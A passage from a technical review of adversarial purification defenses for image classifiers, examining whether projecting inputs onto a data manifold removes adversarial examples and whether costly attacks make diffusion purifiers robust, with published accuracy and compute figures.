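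The theorem by Kassis and colleagues doesn't establish that a perturbation within the bound can meet this condition.

### Three sets called "the manifold"

Much of the literature describes purification as a return to the manifold. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes DiffPure as projecting inputs back toward the natural-image manifold. The word can refer to three different sets:

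- The true set of natural images, which nobody can write down for photographs.
- The set of images that a generative model can produce. For a GAN, this is the range of G.
- The set of images that the purifier leaves unchanged.

The argument depends only on whether an image belongs to the third set. The three sets would coincide for a perfect generator with a perfect projection, but not in existing purifiers. Defense-GAN's search usually moves an image that its own generator produced, so the second and third sets differ. Wang and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers make structured changes to clean images, so natural images need not belong to the third set either. PixelDefend's adaptive version can instead change too little, since it leaves any sufficiently probable image unchanged, including adversarial ones.

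Even the true data manifold may lack a sharp boundary. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) distinguishes on-manifold from off-manifold directions by how much the data varies along them, so the difference is one of degree.

An image's membership in the natural set also does not show that the classifier labels it correctly. Yuezhang and Wei measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections in a trained network's representation. Purification brought attacked images closer to clean ones by this measure, but a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy across samplers and noise levels.

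### Errors on a known manifold

It is hard to tell whether an adversarial photograph lies on the natural manifold or only near it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using synthetic data. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which. In the main experiment, the spheres had 500 dimensions.

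A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million fresh ones. A PGD attack with a modified projection step then rescaled the point to its original radius after each update, so the point never left the sphere and its true label never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

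A perfect purifier for this dataset only has to rescale each point to the nearer of the two radii, and it would leave all these errors in place. But the spheres are only 0.3 apart, so an attacker could also push a point on the inner sphere outwards by slightly more than 0.15, and this purifier would move it to the wrong sphere. For this network, leaving the manifold therefore takes a slightly smaller perturbation, on average, than reaching an on-manifold error. The on-manifold errors would matter most with a larger gap between the classes or a less accurate classifier.

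Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this data. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof uses a known result about spheres: among all error sets of a given size, a single round cap keeps the average point furthest away. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's area lies close to any given equator, so even a small cap is near most points. With n = 500, the formula gives about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for one in a million. Cutting the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance.

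This distance was close to the limit in all 60 trained networks, which covered three architectures. Below 100 dimensions, though, the attack found no errors in the trained networks.

It is unclear how far this carries over to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robustness at a given error rate than the geometry of the spheres does.

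### On-manifold errors as generalization errors

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) defines an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image that f mislabels although the original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. This excludes images whose true class has changed. For example, if an attacker reshapes a 5 until it is more likely a 6, a classifier that labels it "6" is correct.

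The experiments used one artificial dataset whose manifold is known exactly, made of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and distortions. They also used handwritten characters (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces. For these three datasets, a generative model combining a VAE with a GAN approximated the manifold of each class.

Ordinary PGD examples, with a bound of 0.3 per pixel, left the manifold almost at right angles. On the font data, projecting them back almost always returned the original image. This is the best evidence so far for the idea behind purification, but Stutz and colleagues gave the projection an advantage that a real purifier lacks. They kept the letter and font fixed at their true values, so the projection could not end at another letter.

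To attack along the manifold, they encoded the image as a latent code z, a short list of numbers from which the model can rebuild it, and looked for a change ζ that maximizes

L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y )  with every entry of ζ at most 0.3 in size,

where dec turns a code into an image. Using a separate model for each class keeps the label from changing, as far as the model is accurate. The attack found examples on all the datasets, though these were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. They were recognizable edits, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. The limit applies to the code and not to the pixels, so these images don't automatically satisfy the first condition of the argument. Stutz and colleagues describe them as perceptually close to the originals, but note that ordinary adversarial examples usually change the image less.

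They then trained five classifiers at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. The on-manifold attack succeeded less often as test error fell, most clearly on the fonts and EMNIST, while the success rate of ordinary PGD hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold errors are generalization errors, meaning mistakes on new images from the data distribution. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also lowered test error, but by less where the generative model was less accurate.

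The sphere experiments suggest that this conclusion may weaken in high dimensions. With learned models, Stutz and colleagues searched only ten-dimensional codes, and Gilmer and colleagues' attack on the spheres failed in low dimensions. In several hundred dimensions, however, a network with no measurable test error still had errors near most points. If natural photographs vary in that many ways, on-manifold attacks may decline much more slowly with test error than they did on EMNIST.

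### Pairs of generated images

In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal and colleagues search over pairs of generator codes, z and z′, instead of starting from a given photograph. If the defense accepts only images within η of the generator's range, then a clean image and an attacked one at most ε apart project to images at most 2η + ε apart. The attack looks for the pair of generated images within that distance whose classifier outputs differ most. This covers everything an attacker could achieve, including by exploiting the purifier's inexact search.

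On faces, Jalal and colleagues allowed an average squared difference of about 0.0002 per colour value. The pairs their attack found often differed in small details that matter to the task, such as facial hair. Generated faces have no true labels, so the two faces in a pair may really belong to different classes, and a change of answer between them is not clearly an error. These pairs are therefore weaker evidence than the errors on the spheres.

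Projection had failed in principle, so they turned to the classifier. For MNIST, they began with a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 bound of 1.5 and repeated the following about ten times:

1. Find 50 pairs of codes that the current network treats differently.
2. Take one small training step that brings its outputs for each pair closer together.
3. Continue ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data.

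The resulting classifier has no purifier in front of it. The table shows accuracy on MNIST test images under 40-step PGD. TRADES is another adversarial training method.

| ℓ2 bound | Adversarial training | TRADES | Training with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

The last column falls by only one point when the bound grows by two thirds, while the other two fall by 14 and 22 points. Such a small drop is a warning sign of gradient masking. Running PGD for 100 steps changed almost nothing, but more steps along a poor gradient would not reveal the problem. A black-box attack would be a better check, and without one the 95.21% is doubtful.

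On faces, similar training reduced the share of pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%. The generator's flaws also limit the method. When Jalal and colleagues used too many generated pairs on MNIST, the classifier could overfit to the generator's artefacts and guess at random on real digits.

### Examples made with diffusion models

GANs and VAEs from 2018 approximated natural images crudely, and diffusion models come much closer. In *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to make realistic adversarial images. Their method, Diff-PGD, generates these images with essentially the surrogate attack on DiffPure, using about four large denoising steps in place of 100.

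The method returns the updated image xⁿ, which stays within the ℓ∞ bound, and its purified version x₀ⁿ, which looks natural and which the classifier should mislabel. Xue and colleagues report that their images resist purification better than ordinary PGD examples.

Neither xⁿ nor x₀ⁿ has all three properties the argument requires. The purifier changes xⁿ, and x₀ⁿ may be more than ε from the original. Purifying x₀ⁿ again with fresh noise would change it too. The pair satisfies the restated condition if f mislabels most purified copies of xⁿ, but that could happen because the denoiser handles xⁿ badly rather than because f misclassifies natural images.

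Other diffusion attacks fit the argument less closely because they drop the pixel bound. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changes the model's latent code with no ℓp limit on the image. Its attack is also called DiffAttack but is unrelated to the one by Kang and colleagues. *TRAIL* (2025) warns that the repeated denoising in such attacks may visibly change the image.

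*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) gives clearer evidence that on-manifold errors exist with modern generators. It describes an attack that changes a diffusion model's starting noise, then runs the whole generation process to produce images that a detector of AI-generated images classifies as real. The true label is certain because the model generated every image. Training on these images raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 79.19% to 94.63%, a much larger gain than from training on pixel-bounded attacks. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold errors are generalization errors. The result has little bearing on purification, though, because the attack does not have to stay near any particular original image.

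### What could still make projection useful

Projection does leave the attacker fewer images to choose from. Someone attacking Defense-GAN can only reach pictures of digits, while someone attacking a bare classifier can add any speckle. This helps the defense only if f makes few errors on the images still within reach, and curvature can extend that reach to 2ε, as with the circle. A smaller space is also easier to search. Jalal and colleagues list this as an advantage of their attack, because it searches for a short code instead of a whole image.

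Projection may also force the attacker to make larger changes, nearly 50% larger in the attack on an ideal Defense-GAN. This helps the defense if the threat model's bound allows the smaller change but not the larger one. It helps little at the bound of 4.0 that later attacks used.

Even this increase probably overstates how much the defense helps. The attack submits a generated image, so part of the change only moves x onto the generator's range and does not help fool the classifier. If the range is flat near x, the attacker can skip that part. Let p be the projection of x, and let p + d be a generated image that f mislabels. Then x + d also projects to p + d, and it differs from x only by d.

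A better classifier could remove the on-manifold errors, leaving the purifier to deal with everything else. On the spheres this is possible. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose output is a weighted sum of the squared (rotated) coordinates, with one weight per dimension. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the weights were in this range and no adversarial examples remained. After training on one million points, at least 325 weights were outside the range, although the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a different method that needs only a modest amount of training data and makes almost no errors on the same dataset, with or without an attack.

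For this to work on photographs, f has to correctly classify nearly all natural images within reach of x, which is a much stronger requirement than low test error. The purifier also has to map every other input within reach to an image of the right class. Stutz and colleagues' projection did this on the font data when given the letter, but no diffusion purifier has come close at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

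Results so far are discouraging for diffusion purifiers placed in front of adversarially trained classifiers. In the DiffHammer study, the strongest attack usually reduced robust accuracy below that of the classifier alone. However, those classifiers had learned from pixel-bounded attacks on unpurified images, so a classifier trained against errors on the purifier's outputs might do better.

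## Whether a costly attack makes a defense robust

The attacks that lowered DiffPure's accuracy took a lot of computation. A defender might count that as protection, because even if adversarial images exist, finding one may take more computing time than an attacker is willing to spend. Designers of purifiers have long made this argument. Song and colleagues pointed out that their failed attack on PixelDefend took 10 hours for 100 images, and Samangouei and colleagues cited Defense-GAN's higher accuracy under attack when its search ran for more steps. Whether the argument holds depends on how fast the attacker's computation grows compared with the defender's.

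### Limits on the attacker's computing power

Athalye and colleagues hold that a defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, and that a threat model should not artificially restrict the attacker's computation, for instance to fewer than several thousand iterations. Robust accuracy is meant to measure whether a misclassified image exists within the perturbation bound, which does not depend on how long an attack takes to find it.

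Claims that an attack needs too much computation can also be wrong. Xie and colleagues defended ImageNet classifiers by resizing each image to a random size and padding it with zeros at a random position. They tested the defense with an attack over a small, fixed set of size and position combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack over many more of them "computationally impossible". There are only about 12,500 combinations, and EOT can sample a few of them at each step. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, counting an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

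Their objection to artificial limits doesn't rule out relying on limits that no attacker could get around. Security engineers routinely rely on attacks requiring too much time or computing power. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with specified tools, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could break all the ciphers in everyday use.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a learning problem in which, as in cryptography, computational hardness protects the classifier from attackers with bounded computing power. The construction modifies a natural learning problem, and the paper leaves open whether an unmodified task such as image classification can have the same protection. It also proves that any nontrivial robustness of this kind requires computational hardness.

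A defender who relies on attacks requiring a lot of computation should be able to say which hard problem the attacker must solve. The designers of the purifiers considered here have not identified one. A white-box attacker knows the weights, so the only secret is the noise, and the attacker doesn't have to guess it because one image can fool the system on many draws of the noise.

### Constant multiples and exponential growth

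The full-gradient attack on DiffPure by Li and colleagues used K = 200 updates, M = 20 EOT runs per update and N = 100 denoising steps. That makes 400,000 forward evaluations of the denoising network per image. The recomputation for checkpointing and the backward passes roughly triple this to the equivalent of 1.2 million, while one defended classification takes 100. The ratio is

3 · K · M · N / N = 3 · K · M = 12,000.

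The chain length N cancels out of the ratio of the attacker's work to the defender's. Making the chain ten times longer multiplies the work of an attack by ten, but also the work of classifying every ordinary image.

In cryptography, the attacker's work grows much faster than the user's as keys get longer. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES, the standard cipher, raises the user's work from 10 rounds of scrambling to 14, but it multiplies the work of an attacker who tries every key by 2¹²⁸. By comparison, a ratio of 12,000 corresponds to searching through a key of fewer than 14 bits.

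Slowing an attack by a constant factor can still be useful. Websites store passwords using deliberately slow functions, which delay the site and a thief by the same factor. This works because the site runs the function once per login, while a thief who has stolen the database may have to run it billions of times. An attack on a purifier needs only about 4,000 gradients, so the slowdown applies to far fewer computations.

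The calculation assumes that K and M stay the same as the chain grows. In a strongly chaotic purifier, nearby images would drift apart exponentially fast, and the number of runs needed for a usable average gradient might also grow exponentially. Hill and colleagues measured slight chaos in their Langevin purifier, but DiffPure shows no sign of such growth. With K and M unchanged, the attack by Li and colleagues was as effective against 100 deterministic steps as against one, and raising K or M did not make it measurably stronger against the random version.

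### Cheaper attacks

The 1.2 million evaluations are for one attack, and an attacker can often use fewer. The table uses the DiffPure results that Lee and Kim reported in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* and adds the number of forward evaluations. Every result is for 200 updates and 20 EOT runs.

| Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Forward evaluations per image | Robust accuracy |
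|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 4 | 16,000 | 62.93% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 40,000 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 80,000 | 46.84% |
| Adjoint | 100 | 400,000 | 74.38% |

The attack that needed the most computation was the weakest. Among the surrogates, extra computation gave smaller and smaller gains. Lee and Kim stopped at 20 steps because that filled 40 GB of memory.

For gradual noise scheduling, the defense that Lee and Kim built, the ratio of attack to defense computation is even less favourable to the defender. The defense purifies each image in eight rounds with 470 denoising steps in total and combines ten such runs, so one classification takes 4,700 network evaluations. The strongest attack on it used a seven-step surrogate and took 28,000 forward and 28,000 backward evaluations per image, about as much computation as classifying twelve images. It lowered accuracy from 90.16% to 55.82%.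 BPDA, which runs the real purifier forward, lowered accuracy only to 88.40%, although each of its gradients takes 470 evaluations, compared with seven forward and seven backward for the surrogate.

An effective attack on a repeated purifier can take less computation than the exact gradient requires. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested a defense that compresses and decompresses an ImageNet picture with JPEG 50 times. At 8/255, PGD through all 50 rounds left 67.92% accuracy, barely below the 69.92% on clean images, while PGD through a single round left 7.10%. One round changes an image in much the same way as 50, so the attacker got a better gradient with a fiftieth of the computation. Lee and Kim found a milder version of this with diffusion purifiers. Against three rounds, an attack through two worked better than an attack through all three, and against five rounds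 the best attack used three.

The attacker does not need to compute gradients with the defender's sampler. When Lee and Kim attacked the random sampler with gradients from the deterministic one, accuracy was 46.68%, compared with 44.77% for gradients from the random sampler itself, a difference within the spread between runs. Newer graphics cards speed up both the attack and the defense. The ratio of their running times stays the same, but an attack that takes a week today may take a day a few years from now.

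### The defender's delay

DiffPure is slow for every user, even when nobody is attacking. Nie and colleagues timed it on a V100 graphics card, one image at a time.

| Dataset and classifier | Classifier alone | t\* = 0.05 | t\* = 0.1 | t\* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s | 10.56 s | 15.36 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.062 s | 5.58 s | 11.13 s | 17.14 s |

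*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports that, at the settings it used against ℓ∞ attacks, purification made classification about 190 times slower on CIFAR-10 and 276 times slower on ImageNet. It concedes that this rules out real-time use.

Purifying many images together lowers the average computing time per image but not the delay, because a denoising step can't start until the previous one finishes.

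The attacker chooses which images to attack, while the defender has to purify all of them. At a ratio of 12,000, attacking one image takes as much compute as classifying 12,000 images through DiffPure, so the defender uses more compute than the attackers if fewer than one in 12,000 images is attacked.

### What an attack on a diffusion purifier took in 2025

Räber and colleagues mainly studied learned image compression as a purifier, but they also attacked Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier on ImageNet. They tried two approaches, and the one intended to reduce computation required far more than the other.

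The shortcut was a form of BPDA. Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, to imitate the purifier, and used its gradient on the backward pass. The method had worked on Hyperprior, a learned compression model, where PGD through the model itself had no effect at 4/255 and the U-Net's gradients reduced accuracy from 78.73% to 0.98%. It failed on the diffusion purifier. With 100 images at 8/255, accuracy was 68.0% without the attack and 69.0% with it. They suspect that the U-Net could not capture how much the purified image varies from run to run. They stopped there, having used about 2,000 GPU hours, largely because producing pairs of original and purified images for training took so much computation.

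The other approach was PGD with EOT and the full gradient. To fit the gradient in memory, they shortened the defense to nine diffusion steps, then ran 100 updates at 8/255 on 64 images that the system had classified correctly. Accuracy on these images averaged 28.1% over the last 50 updates. Since the system classifies 70.7% of clean images correctly, that corresponds to 19.9% accuracy overall. The attack took two days on two A100s, or 1.5 GPU-hours per image.

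This was about a twentieth of the GPU time spent on the U-Net. The comparison is rough, since the experiments may have used different GPUs, and a working U-Net could have been reused on many images. With only 64 images, the 28.1% has a standard error of almost six percentage points, and the nine-step purifier may be easier to attack than the full one. But the experiment does put a price on a successful attack, about three dollars per image if an A100 rents for two dollars an hour.

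### Who can check a claim

Three dollars will deter few people who have something to gain from a misclassified image. A slow defense is a much bigger obstacle for an evaluator, who has to attack hundreds of images, usually with several settings. At an hour and a half each, 512 images take 32 days on one card. The 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which Räber and colleagues used for most of their compression experiments, would take more than eight years.

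When an attack is slow, evaluators test fewer images, which makes small differences between defenses hard to detect. Suppose two defenses have robust accuracies near 50% that differ by three points, and an evaluator tests each on its own random sample. Each sample needs about 2,200 images for that difference to reach two standard errors. At the speed Lee and Kim measured for gradients through 30 network calls, this would take six weeks per defense on one A100.

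Testing both defenses on the same images reduces the effect of sample difficulty, since a hard image then counts against both. Scores from different samples should not be compared directly. On the ImageNet sample used by Nie and colleagues, DiffPure led the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 by three points. That classifier scored 37.89% on the sample but 34.96% on RobustBench, so comparing DiffPure with the leaderboard figure would show a lead of six points.

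No fixed correction can remove this kind of error. Most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers scored higher on the sample under the ℓ∞ bound, but seven of ten scored lower under the ℓ2 bound.

Evaluators also save computation by stopping the attack early, which can make a defense look more robust than it is. CRDR, a learned compression model that can be set to produce realistic images, processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while the purifier of Lee and Kim takes over an hour. Räber and colleagues could therefore attack CRDR for 400 updates on 5,000 images. At 8/255, its accuracy was 24.36% after ten updates, 10.86% after 50 and 6.46% after 400.

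They nevertheless describe the two defenses as comparably robust at 4/255, based on 35.88% robust accuracy for CRDR after ten attack updates and the published 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier. After 400 updates, CRDR's accuracy fell to 19.22%. The purifier's figure comes from 20 updates, and it is unknown how far a longer attack would lower it.

The computation required also limits which defenses get tested. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions make a purifier hard to attack, and they name diffusion-based compression as the most realistic kind. They left it out because the experiments would have taken too much computation, so they have no results for the models that would best test their hypothesis.

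### Stating a cost claim so that it can be tested

"Attacks on this defense are computationally expensive" is hard to refute, because it names no price. A testable version would specify:

1. the defended system as it actually runs, with the perturbation bound and what the attacker knows;
2. a budget per image, in forward and backward network evaluations, since hours depend on the hardware;
3. the accuracy that remains after the strongest known attack within that budget, and within several smaller and larger ones;
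4. the defender's own cost per image in the same unit, and how both costs change when the defender lengthens the chain or adds noise.

For example, the 20-step surrogate reduces DiffPure to 46.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 80,000 forward evaluations per image, which would refute a claim that getting below 50% takes at least 100,000. Protection in the cryptographic sense would require the attacker's computation to multiply each time the defender's computation rises by a fixed amount. One measurement at one chain length cannot support that, however much computation the attack needed.

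Checking an attack's results takes much less computation than producing them. If evaluators published their adversarial images, anyone could purify each one ten times with fresh noise and count the errors. For 512 images and DiffPure's 100 steps, this takes 512,000 forward evaluations, less than half the work of the full-gradient attack on a single image. A group without the compute to search for adversarial images could therefore confirm that a defense had failed, but confirming that a defense withstands attack would require repeating the search.
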